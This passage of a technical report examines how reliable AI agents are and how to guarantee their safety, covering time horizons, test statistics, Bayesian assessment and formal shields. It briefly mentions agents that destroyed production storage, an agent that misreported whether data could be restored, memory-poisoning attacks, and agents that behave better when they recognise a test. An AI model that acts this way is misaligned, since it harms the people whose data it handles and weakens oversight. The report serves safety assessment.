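An agent has more opportunities to go wrong on a longer task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with time horizons. A model's 50% horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports METR's 2025 finding that leading models almost always succeeded on tasks of under four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks of over four hours.

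The horizons have grown quickly since then. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated 50% horizons of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

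METR also estimates an 80% horizon, which is shorter because the model has to succeed more often. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, found that it was doubling every 4.2 months. The gap between the two horizons depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever a task takes twice as long, and a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours:

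| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute |

The halving rule is an assumption, and only thousands of runs could confirm the lower rows. But the table illustrates how little we can infer about dependable work from a 50% or 80% horizon. At its 80% horizon, a model still fails one task in five. The horizon also doesn't measure how serious those failures are. One agent might stop with an error message every time it fails, while another deletes live data in one failure out of ten. Both could have the same 80% horizon, but the second would delete live data in 2% of tasks of that length.

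A long interaction history can also make agents less reliable. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of web agents that succeeded 40–50% of the time on short versions of a task, but less than 10% of the time when the same task came within a long history of earlier interactions. The agents still had access to the information they needed, but they mostly lost track of the goal or got stuck repeating themselves.

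### How companies work around unreliable agents

Companies that deploy agents respond by giving them less work to do before a person checks it. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, a ten-step task succeeds 90% of the time, but a hundred-step task succeeds only 37% of the time. This helps explain why most of the systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed ran at most ten steps at a time.

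Pan and colleagues selected these systems from 306 survey responses. Some were still pilots, as were 6 of the 20 interview cases, but 26% served between tens of thousands and over a million users a day, and another 43% served hundreds. Asked why they built agents, 80% of respondents mentioned productivity and only 12% mentioned reducing risk.

The teams made up for unreliable agents mainly through the design of the system around the model:

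- They often released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less harm and colleagues could watch more closely. Employees were the main users of 52% of the systems.
- Even when customers used the agent, it typically assisted an expert who made the final check.
- They built fixed workflows and wrote instructions largely by hand. About 70% used existing models without further training, partly because this made it easier to switch to a new model.
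- They accepted slow answers. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background, which allowed them to put accuracy ahead of speed.

These precautions limit the damage, but they also make it harder to tell how reliable the agent itself is. If an employee corrects a wrong answer before it reaches a customer, the company's record may show a success. Rabanser and colleagues say that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the output. An agent that is right 90% of the time can be useful in that role but unacceptable when nobody checks its work.

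Few of the teams had a formal way to measure reliability. Three-quarters used no benchmark and relied instead on expert feedback or on comparing versions with real users, and 74% of the surveyed systems depended mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. The teams said that benchmarks for their tasks were scarce and costly to create, and that it sometimes took a long time to learn whether an answer was right. Similarly, if an agent deleted a table in June that only the year-end accounts use, nobody would notice until December.

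## How much testing does a reliability claim need?

An agent that fails on 1.8% of questions, or about one in 55, would still have a 5% chance of answering all 165 GAIA questions correctly, so even a perfect score would not rule out that failure rate. Ruling out lower failure rates takes more tests.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose an agent fails on each request with the same probability p, and its failures are independent of one another. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The assessor wants n to be large enough that an agent at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and solving for n gives

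n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small p this is roughly 3 ÷ p. If the agent fails once during the tests, the assessor needs the n at which an agent at the limit would have a 5% chance of failing at most once:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

| Limit to demonstrate | Tests needed without a failure | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in 1,000 requests | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| One in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |
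| One in 100,000 | 299,572 | 474,385 |

One failure therefore raises the requirement by 58%. These figures hold only if the assessor decides in advance how many failures to allow. Suppose the assessor stops after 2,995 clean tests but continues to 4,742 if there has been one failure. An agent that fails once in 1,000 requests then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing is 7.6% instead of 5%.

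A confidence of 95% means that an agent at or beyond the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that the agent is 95% likely to meet the limit. An agent that meets the limit can also fail the test. The table-clearing agent that waits for two independent "abandoned" readings deletes a live table once in 4,000 requests, a quarter of the rate allowed by a limit of one in 1,000, but it still has a 53% chance of deleting at least one during 2,995 tests.

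The assessor can run fewer tests by testing only the cases where the failure can happen. Only one table in ten is live, so about 2,700 of 2,995 typical requests don't test whether the agent deletes live tables. If the agent instead handles 299 live tables without deleting any, the assessor can be 95% confident that it deletes fewer than 1% of them, and so fails on fewer than one request in 1,000. The test tables must resemble the company's own live tables, and the limit on the failure rate depends on the share of tables that are live. In the finance database, where 30% are live, the same 299 tests support a limit of only three failures per 1,000 requests.

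### From a rate to exposure

A failure probability per request means little until we know how many requests there will be. The chance of at least one failure in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At 0.025% per request and 1,000 requests a day, the chance that the agent deletes at least one live table is about 22% each day and 71% over a five-day week. On average, the company loses a live table every four working days.

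The safety claim in the opening section allowed fewer than one such deletion in 10,000 requests. At this workload, an agent at that limit would delete about 25 live tables in a year of 250 working days. To keep the chance of any deletion during the year below 5%, the failure probability would have to be below one in 4.9 million. Demonstrating that takes 14.6 million failure-free tests. More generally, a claim of this kind needs about 58 failure-free tests for every future request it covers.

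### Why testing cannot support extreme claims

Safety engineers have worked with strict numerical targets for decades. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) takes the strictest level, SIL 4, to mean at most one failure in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. For civil airliners, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of fewer than one "catastrophic failure condition" per billion hours. It also mentions a processor for urban trains that had to fail less than once in a trillion hours.

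| Target | Failure-free operation needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| SIL 3: one failure in 1,000 demands | 2,995 demands |
| SIL 4: one failure in 10,000 demands | 29,956 demands |
| Airliner: one failure in a billion hours | About 340,000 years |
| Urban train processor: one failure in a trillion hours | About 340 million years |

Limits per demand and limits per hour are hard to compare. A shutdown system that receives one demand a year and fails once in 10,000 demands has a failure rate of about 1.1 per 100 million hours, roughly ten times the airliner limit. An agent with the same failure probability and 1,000 requests a day would fail once every ten days on average. A company therefore can't use a SIL figure for its agent without considering how often the agent acts.

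The targets for software are also less strict than they first appear. Littlewood and Strigini note that the airliner figure excludes software faults. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, report that at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, the limit of one failure in 10,000 demands applied to a hardwired backup, while the software-based primary system had a limit of one in 1,000. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

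The airliner requirement is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a critical system that just meets it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test flight software with a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

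Flight software is hard to test partly because it processes ten or more inputs every second. Butler and Finelli accept that testing a system with one input a day to the same requirement would take only 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Agents are closer to the system with one input a day. If a test takes one minute, 100 copies of an agent can complete 299,572 tests in about two days and 14.6 million in just over three months. Checking the results may take longer than running the tests, because somebody has to know which tables really were live.

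Long tests are needed even if faults are repaired as they appear. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with a command and control system. After 40 failures, its total running time in tests was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the expected time to the next one. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see another long run without failure as the only way to gain confidence that it has not.

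A long clean record also predicts less than one might expect. Suppose an assessor starts by treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After k failure-free requests, the chance that the next m are failure-free too is

(k + 1) ÷ (k + m + 1)

After 4,602 successes without a failure, the probability that every request succeeds is 99% for the next 46 requests, 82% for the next 1,000, and only 50% for the next 4,602. The chance of another equally long run without failure is about even, however long the record. Littlewood and Strigini attribute such limits to a shortage of information, not to poor statistical models. Claiming high reliability from a failure record alone requires observing the system for a very long time.

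### Starting from a few defensible beliefs

Tests are rarely the only evidence about a system. Bayesian inference can combine them with what the assessor already knows, but it needs a prior, which is a probability for every possible value of the failure probability. Few assessors could justify one in full. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only a partial description. One of Salako and Zhao's examples works as follows:

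1. The assessor states a belief that the existing evidence supports. Here it is 75% confidence, before any tests, that the software fails at most once in 100,000 demands.
2. The assessor chooses the limit to demonstrate, here one failure in 10,000 demands.
3. Out of all the priors that agree with the stated belief, the assessor calculates which one gives the lowest confidence after the tests. This worst prior places the 75% at exactly one in 100,000, the least reliable value that the belief allows. It places the other 25% just above one in 10,000, where the software misses the limit but has the best chance of passing.
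4. Bayes' rule updates the worst prior with the test results.

After n failure-free tests, the assessor's confidence that the software meets the limit is at least

0.75 × 0.99999^n ÷ (0.75 × 0.99999^n + 0.25 × 0.9999^n)

This reaches 95% after about 20,500 tests, compared with 29,956 in the basic calculation. Unlike the 95% in the basic calculation, this 95% is the probability that the limit holds, given the stated belief. The saving depends on that belief, and an assessor who started with 10% confidence instead of 75% would need about 57,100 tests.

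For a new kind of agent, the initial confidence is the weakest part of the argument. An assessor can base it on earlier tests, design reviews and experience with comparable systems, but someone who has only seen the agent do well in demonstrations has no good reason to start at 75%.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) applies the same approach to future operation. Suppose the requirement is a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands without failure. An assessor who considers all failure probabilities equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands. A conservative assessor might keep only three facts from that prior: how much probability lies below one in a million, above one in 10,000, and between the two. This assessor needs 46,861 failure-free demands.

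The tenfold difference comes from where the worst prior puts the probability it assigns to failure rates above one in 10,000. The original prior spreads this probability evenly up to certain failure, so a few tests rule out most of it. The worst prior concentrates it at a failure rate of about one in 4,200, where software can pass thousands of tests and still fail soon afterwards. After one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

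After a failure, a developer may prefer to fix the fault and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite an earlier result by Littlewood and Wright showing that keeping the whole record and assuming the fix changed nothing is stricter. Under the equal-likelihood prior, a fresh start requires 4,602 clean demands. If the failure came on demand 100 and the assessor keeps the record, the software has to handle another 9,129.

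Confidence that the software has no faults makes a much larger difference. If the assessor is 90% sure of this and assumes nothing about how often the software would fail otherwise, then after a failure-free run of any length, the chance of another equally long one is at least 97%, instead of about 50%. Such confidence may be reasonable for a very simple shutdown system. Salako and Zhao reject it for self-driving software because that software relies on imperfect machine learning, and the same objection applies to agents built on language models.

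### When tests pass or fail together

The calculations so far assume that test results are independent. Salako and Zhao relax this assumption with a two-parameter model, where x is the probability that any given demand ends in failure and λ is the probability that a failure is followed by another. The tests are independent when λ = x. When λ is larger than x, failures cluster, and so do successes. When λ = 1, the software either passes every test or fails every test, so only the first test provides any information.

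Repeated runs of the same task are not independent, since GPT-5.5 was far more likely to fail a τ-bench task that it had already failed once. Results on different tasks may not be independent either if the tasks are too similar. Suppose 2,995 tests consist of 100 groups of near-copies, and the tests within each group pass or fail together. Passing all of them is then only as much evidence as passing 100 independent tests, and it supports an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%.

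Often the assessor can't tell whether the tests are related, but CBI can include this doubt as another belief. The table below adds a 1% chance of positive correlation to the example with 75% initial confidence, using Salako and Zhao's worst-case prior:

| Failure-free tests | Confidence if the tests are certainly independent | Confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
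| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 200,000 | Over 99.99% | 91% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.99% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.3% |

Doubt about whether the tests are independent hardly matters at first. But software that fails once in 100,000 demands should fail about ten times in a million tests, so a long run without failures becomes suspicious. Under the worst-case prior, the remaining explanation is that the tests all succeed together, perhaps because they are too easy or because the program that marks them misses failures. Salako and Zhao prove that if the prior rules out perfect software and the assessor gives any probability to positive correlation, conservative confidence falls to zero as failure-free tests accumulate.

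Confidence falls even though a million clean tests could mean that the software is much better than one failure in 100,000, because the assessor's stated beliefs don't require the worst prior to allow for that possibility. If the assessor's 75% referred to software without any faults, confidence would instead level off at 98.7%. The fall therefore shows a limit on what more tests of the same kind can prove, and doesn't predict that the software will fail. The assessor has to examine the tests themselves, for instance by planting known failures to see whether the marking program catches them. An agent that behaves better because it recognises a test creates the same problem, since repeating the test would not reveal this behaviour.

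Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken a reliability claim. Salako and Zhao find that 100,000 failure-free tests support a limit of about one failure in 21,000 at 99% confidence if the tests are independent. If there is a 0.35% chance that the results are positively correlated, the limit rises to one in ten. A few failures can help, because a mix of passes and failures rules out software that passes or fails every test together. Confidence can then approach certainty again, but only after many more successes.

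### What the records have to contain

Test cases also have to represent real use. Littlewood and Strigini insist on this because the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and they knew of no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. An assessor should therefore draw test requests in the same proportions as in real use, or correct for the difference, as in the test with 299 live tables.

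*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines how much detail the records need. It considers a safety monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre, but some records show only that it failed. In the paper's example, the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor fails less than about once in nine billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a chosen limit.

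Recording the type of failure makes no difference as long as the monitor never fails. If it fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, the assessor needs roughly 10 billion more successes to regain 95% confidence when the record omits the type of failure, and about 10 trillion when the record includes it. Without a separate minimum for the probability of each type of failure, confidence drops to zero and no number of successes restores it.

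More detail leads to a more cautious conclusion because the assessor's belief covers only the total failure probability. In the worst case, a reliable monitor would almost never make the particular mistake that occurred, so the mistake is strong evidence that the monitor is unreliable. An assessor who in good faith uses only the number of mistakes misses this evidence and may be too optimistic. When the types of mistake are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the lowest confidence.

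No agent has a record of trillions of requests, but a company that logs only "error" will have the same difficulty telling whether the agent deleted a live table or left an abandoned one in place. Sometimes nobody observes the outcome. If the monitor makes the car brake and nothing happens, the braking may still have been unnecessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Similarly, when an agent keeps a table, the company may never learn whether the table was safe to delete.

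### Letting safe operation earn wider use

If tests before release can't support a strict claim, the developer can collect some of the evidence while the system is in use. Salako and Muhammad describe a method for this called "confidence bootstrapping", which Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed in 2022. The developer releases the system in stages and uses CBI to calculate how confident it can be that the system will run without failure for a limited period. Exposure is small at first, and each safe stage supports a stronger prediction for the next.

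The equal-likelihood prior gives a rough idea of the pace, although it is not conservative. If the company accepts a 5% chance of failure in each stage, each stage can be at most about one-nineteenth as long as the record so far. After 2,995 clean tests, the first stage covers 157 requests. Doubling the record takes about 14 stages, and the chance of a failure somewhere along the way is about 50%, the same as without stages.

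Staging therefore limits how many databases the agent can reach when the first failure happens and gives the company a chance to stop, but it does not make the agent more reliable. It works only if the company can tolerate the failure and notices it in time. If nobody misses a deleted table until the year-end accounts, the stage will count as a success and the company may extend the agent to more databases before then.

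### Where agents break the assumptions

Requests to an agent may not be independent, because the agent can carry notes, permissions and unfinished work from one request to the next. If it wrongly records that a project has closed, it may later delete every table belonging to that project. Pan, Hong and Xie cite experiments in which attackers planted false memories that later steered an agent's actions. An assessor who resets the agent before each test would miss such failures.

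Adding a second agent as a check does not remove the need for testing either. If each agent misses one failure in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same failure once in a million. But Pan, Hong and Xie report that agents built on the same model often fail together, so the two probabilities can't be multiplied. Testing the pair directly to support a limit of one failure in a million requests would take about three million requests without a failure. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to claims about separately written versions of flight software, because no feasible experiment could confirm that the versions fail independently at such low failure rates.

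The calculations also assume that the system stays the same. Suppose a provider updates the model every 90 days and the company handles 1,000 requests a day. Each version handles at most 90,000 requests, so even with no failures, the company can support a limit no stricter than about one failure in 30,000 requests, and only on the last day before the next update. If an agent rewrites its own instructions every night, each version handles only 1,000 requests, which is enough for a limit of 0.3% if none fail. Some CBI methods can carry evidence over from an earlier version, but the assessor has to justify the belief that the change was an improvement, which is difficult when new models have broken working agents before.

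Finally, the agent's own actions can change the mix of requests. Suppose the table-clearing agent deletes after a single "abandoned" reading and has worked through 1,000 tables. About 95 live tables and 45 abandoned ones remain, so the share of live tables has risen from 10% to 68%. If the company runs the agent again on these tables, and the check's errors are independent of those in the first pass, it will delete a live table in 3.4% of requests instead of 0.5%. The agent still deletes 5% of the live tables it handles, so it would stay within a limit stated per live table that it met in the first pass, but could exceed one stated per request.

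## Can harmful actions be ruled out when the agent cannot see the full state?

No matter how many tests the table-clearing agent passes, they can only put a likely upper limit on how often it deletes live tables. Ruling out such deletions requires a proof based on a model of what the agent can do and what may happen as a result. The proof covers every run the model allows, including untested ones, but it applies to the company's databases only if the model describes them correctly.

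### Three strengths of guarantee

| Guarantee under the model | Meaning | In the table-clearing example |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | Harm never occurs in any possible run | No sequence of events ends with a live table deleted |
| Almost sure | Harm has probability zero | The chance of deleting a live table is exactly zero |
| Probabilistic | The probability of harm stays below a stated limit | The agent deletes a live table in fewer than one in 10,000 requests |

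For avoiding harm, the first two are equivalent if the model has finitely many states. Any possible harm occurs after a finite number of steps, each with a probability above zero, so the whole sequence also has a probability above zero.

Guaranteeing an outcome on every possible run differs from guaranteeing it with probability one when the agent also has to finish a task. Suppose a command works half the time and the agent retries until it succeeds. An endless run of failures is possible but has probability zero, so the agent succeeds with probability one, or "almost surely". In *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) require the agent to avoid bad states and reach its goal, both with probability one.

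### How a shield works

A shield for a POMDP keeps a list of the hidden states that are still possible. The list is a belief state without the probabilities, and researchers call it the belief support. The shield works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, a solver finds the lists that are safe, meaning that some way of acting from there is certain to avoid harm whichever listed state is the real one. Together these lists form the "winning region".
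2. When the agent proposes an action, the shield works out every list that could result. It permits the action only if all of them are in the winning region.
3. After the action, the shield updates the list and removes any state that could not have produced the new observation.

The shield has to look ahead because a harmless action can lead to a state where no safe action remains. Suppose the agent can archive a table, but the system erases archived tables after 90 days. Archiving a table that might be live is acceptable only because the agent can restore it before then. If the table might still be live on the last day, the shield would allow the agent only to restore it.

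Junges and colleagues prove that which lists are safe does not depend on the probabilities. The builder of a shield therefore needs to know what can happen, but not how often. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) shows that the model can include events that never happen, as long as it includes all those that do. The extra events only make the shield more cautious. If the shield must also keep the goal within reach, the model has to contain exactly the right events, because an event that never happens could make the goal seem reachable when it isn't.

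### Deleting tables under a shield

Harm here means the permanent loss of a live table. The shield starts with both "live" and "abandoned" on its list. The status check then reads "abandoned", but live tables produce that reading 5% of the time, so "live" stays on the list. With noisy readings alone, the shield never permits the agent to delete anything, even if ten independent "abandoned" readings leave a chance of only about one in 55 trillion that the table is live.

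The agent can still do useful work by archiving a table, which removes it from the live database but keeps a full copy for as long as anyone might need it. If the table turns out to be live, some software fails until the agent restores it, but the company loses no data. The shield therefore permits archiving whether the table is live or abandoned. If the company also counted the interruption as harm, the shield would block archiving too.

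The agent can delete a table only after an observation that a live table could not produce. Suppose every live table is certain to be used within any 30-day period and the access log is exact. If the log shows no use for 30 days, the table can't be live, so the shield removes "live" from its list and permits deletion. The agent can archive the table while it waits, as long as the log also records failed attempts to use it. This argument holds regardless of what share of the database's tables are live.

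The guarantee now depends on those two assumptions. A table used only for the year-end accounts breaks the first, and the shield would let the agent delete it in June. A table that a developer reconnects on day 29 and first reads on day 31 also breaks the first assumption. The log breaks the second if it updates a day late or omits access through a backup copy. In each case the proof is valid, but it doesn't apply to this company because one of its assumptions is false.

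Errors in the other direction only waste storage. If a forgotten backup job reads an abandoned table every night, the table never goes 30 days without logged use, so it stays in the archive indefinitely.

### Do shields work in experiments?

Researchers have tested POMDP shields mainly on simulated robots that move around a grid. In one task, a rover has to cross the grid without running out of fuel, although its position and fuel readings are noisy. In another, a robot has to reach an exit while avoiding a faster pursuer, which the robot can see only at close range unless it uses a turn to scan the whole grid.

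Junges and colleagues computed the winning regions, and Carr and colleagues used the resulting shields to train agents by reinforcement learning. Sheng, Parker and Feng added shields to a planner that chooses each action by simulating possible futures (*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, 2023). Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu split large tasks into parts and built a shield for each part (*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, 2025).

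| Study | Tasks | Time to compute the shields | Harm with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junges and colleagues | 12, with 37 to 13,021 states | 2 to 753 seconds | None |
| Carr and colleagues (2022) | 6, with 37 to 5,976 states | 2 to 167 seconds | None |
| Sheng and colleagues | 9, with 37 to 1.2 million states | Seconds in most cases, but single shields for three tasks were unfinished after an hour | None |
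| Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) | 16, with 37 to at least 49,235 states | 2 to 9,601 seconds | None |

Unshielded agents did much worse. In the 2022 study, agents trained with one common learning method broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and still broke it after training. Giving an agent the list of possible states without blocking any actions did not make it safe. When the researchers abruptly removed the shield partway through training, violations returned, averaging 1,867 during training. Removing it gradually cut the average to 27, so the agents had learned much, but not all, of what the shield required.

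The harm column is weaker evidence than it looks because the simulated world and the shield came from the same model. The lack of violations shows that the software enforced the model's rules correctly, but not whether a model of a real robot or database is accurate.

The main difficulty is computation, because the number of possible lists can grow exponentially with the number of states. One task with 816 states had about 10²⁶ lists. A standard method that builds a model of all the lists finished on only 3 of the 12 tasks that Junges and colleagues tried. Their method avoids building that model. It can miss some safe lists, although it did not appear to in these tests.

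Splitting tasks into parts let Sheng and colleagues shield all nine of theirs, including the one with 1.2 million states. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu claim to handle tasks a hundred times larger than earlier methods could, but the sizes they list support only about a fivefold gain. They also chose the parts by hand, which is easier for a grid with four quadrants than for a company's software. Their figures for unshielded agents are identical to those from 2022, so the figures don't independently confirm that comparison.

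Sheng and colleagues also point out that a shield working from a sample of possible states can miss a dangerous one. After three independent "abandoned" readings, the chance that a table is live is about one in 62,000. A sample of 10,000 states would include no state in which the table is live about 85% of the time, and a shield relying on that sample would permit deletion. The exact list of possible states would still include "live".

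Safety can also reduce performance. With a shield, an agent that moved at random in the pursuit task reached the exit only 8% of the time, because a shield blocks bad moves without pointing out good ones. In the refuelling task, the shield made the rover turn back to recharge whenever it might otherwise run out, so on very short runs an unshielded rover sometimes did better by taking the risk. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that, of two shields for groups of agents, one prevented all collisions and still let trained agents reach their targets, while the other was so restrictive that trained agents did little better than random ones.

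### Allowing a small risk

An almost-sure shield treats a risk of one in 55 trillion the same as a risk of one in two. A probabilistic guarantee is more flexible but harder to enforce. A common design, the δ-shield, blocks any action that raises the risk of harm by more than a set factor. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that a δ-shield does not keep the total risk below any particular limit, because small risks add up. For example, two actions that each carry an independent 6% risk have a combined risk of 11.6%, which exceeds a limit of 10%.

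A shield could instead keep a running total of the risk. After two independent "abandoned" readings, each deletion has about a 0.03% chance of destroying a live table. If the company accepts a 5% chance of losing any live table over the whole job, the shield can permit at most 162 deletions.

This rule is safe but sometimes stricter than necessary. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always keep the risk within a limit and also avoid interfering with every agent that would have stayed within it. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to one of two databases, a reckless action in either is certain to cause harm, and the limit is 50%. An agent that is reckless after only one outcome of the toss stays within the limit, but one that is reckless after both causes harm every time. After heads, the shield can't observe what the agent would have done after tails, so it must risk either blocking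 an acceptable agent or letting an unacceptable one through.

Heck and colleagues therefore design shields that stay within the limit and become more permissive as they process more of the agent's histories. This can take many histories, and the method assumes the agent sees the full state. An almost-sure shield is simpler because it only has to check what is possible from the current list.

A probabilistic guarantee also depends on probabilities that the company may know only within ranges. Suppose between 5% and 15% of its tables are live, and the status check misses between 3% and 8% of live ones. Deleting after a single "abandoned" reading destroys a live table in 0.15% to 1.2% of requests. Requiring two independent "abandoned" readings lowers the worst case to 0.096%, so the company can claim a limit of one in 1,000 without knowing the exact figures. If both checks always miss the same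 tables, the worst case is still 1.2%.

In longer tasks, the worst combination of probabilities can depend on what the agent does, so a planner has to consider both together. In *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs*, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2021) compute policies with limited memory that meet a requirement for every combination of values in the ranges. These policies are cautious, and may do less useful work when the real values are milder than the worst case. The guarantee also requires the ranges to contain the true values. If a range includes zero, an almost-sure shield has to treat the event as possible.

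### From grids to language-model agents

A shield needs a complete list of the agent's possible actions, and no such list exists for a language-model agent that can write its own commands. The agent at PocketOS removed the storage underneath the database with one call to the cloud provider, so a shield that checks only the database's delete command would not have stopped it. The problem is easier if the agent can only archive, restore or delete a named table through a fixed interface, but the company must then make sure the agent has no other way to reach the data.

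Observations are also hard to model. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) gives the example of an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. A POMDP shield would need a model of which images can arise at each position, which may be infeasible to build. A language-model agent reads logs, emails and web pages, any of which may be wrong. If the model leaves out some of those errors, the guarantee may fail. If it allows for all of them, no message can rule out "live", so the shield blocks every deletion.

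In a May 2026 position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue that language-model agents work in environments where the knowledge shields require is unavailable. However, they describe progress with simpler rules. AgentSpec prevented unsafe actions in over 90% of cases with coding agents, and Agent-C achieved perfect compliance with rules about the order of actions in retail and airline benchmarks.

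Rules of this kind work best when they refer to things the software can observe. A program can verify that a named employee approved a table's deletion before it happened, but it has no comparable way to verify that nobody will need the table in December. An agent could therefore follow the approval rule perfectly and still make a harmful deletion if the employee was mistaken.

### Can anyone write an adequate world model?

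The most ambitious version of this approach is "guaranteed safe AI", which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They propose three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world,
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

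A shield is a small example of the same idea, with the POMDP as the world model, a list of bad states as the specification and the solver as the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to include uncertainty, and they expect AI systems to help people write it.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that formal verification will work for the most serious threats. He argues that a proof about symbols applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. Biology and human society are too complex to model in enough detail, and nobody could collect all the measurements such a model would need. More powerful AI could find proofs faster, but that wouldn't supply the missing measurements.

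Later work tries to avoid relying on a single model. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study how to bound the risk of an action by looking for cautious but plausible explanations of the data. For the table-clearing agent, one explanation might be that every live table is used monthly, and another that some are used once a year. If the second is plausible enough, the system should block the deletion of a table that has gone unused for only 30 days. This helps with the year-end table only if a person or program has included yearly use among the candidate explanations.

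The disagreement is partly about scope. Dickson's objection is strong when the specification is something like "no serious harm to people", because almost anything could affect the outcome, but it is weaker for a database with a fixed set of commands. The company can also change the environment to fit the model. For instance, it could require each team to renew its claim on a table every month, and block access to any table without a current claim. The shield would then need to know only whether a table has a current claim. But the guarantee would be narrower, because a team that forgot to renew could still lose data it needed.

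### Permissions, undo and referral

Companies can use weaker measures that don't require a full world model. The simplest is to give the agent permission to archive tables but not to delete them. This prevents the agent from deleting a live table even if it misjudges the evidence, as long as the permission system works and the agent has no other credentials. Someone else must then decide which tables to delete permanently.

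Archiving a table can be cheaper than deleting it immediately or checking it again. Suppose archiving a live table costs the company $200 in interruptions, while losing it costs $10,000. After one "abandoned" reading, the expected cost is $1.16 plus storage for archiving, and $58 for deletion. A second check followed by deletion or referral has an expected cost of $3.20, so archiving is also cheaper than that if the extra storage costs less than about $2.

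An undo option is useful only if it lasts until somebody notices the mistake. Railway's 48 hours would have been too short for a table needed only for the year-end accounts, but keeping archived copies for 13 months would cover it. The company also has to test that it can restore those copies. It shouldn't rely on the agent to say whether data can be restored, because Replit's agent got this wrong. Some actions, such as sending confidential data to a customer, can't be undone.

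When the agent refers a table to a human reviewer, the reviewer's answer is another noisy observation. Suppose the agent runs two independent checks on each of 1,000 tables. It deletes a table when both results are "abandoned" and refers the roughly 95 tables with conflicting results. On average, 9.5 of the referred tables are live. If the reviewer wrongly approves deletion for 2% of live tables, the overall failure rate rises from 0.025% to 0.044%. But the company can also delete most of the roughly 85 abandoned tables among the referrals, which a more cautious agent would have kept.

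An almost-sure shield would still block deletion after the reviewer's approval unless its model assumed the reviewer never makes mistakes. The company can make referral safer by moving approved tables to the archive before deleting them.

### Why safeguards cannot simply be multiplied

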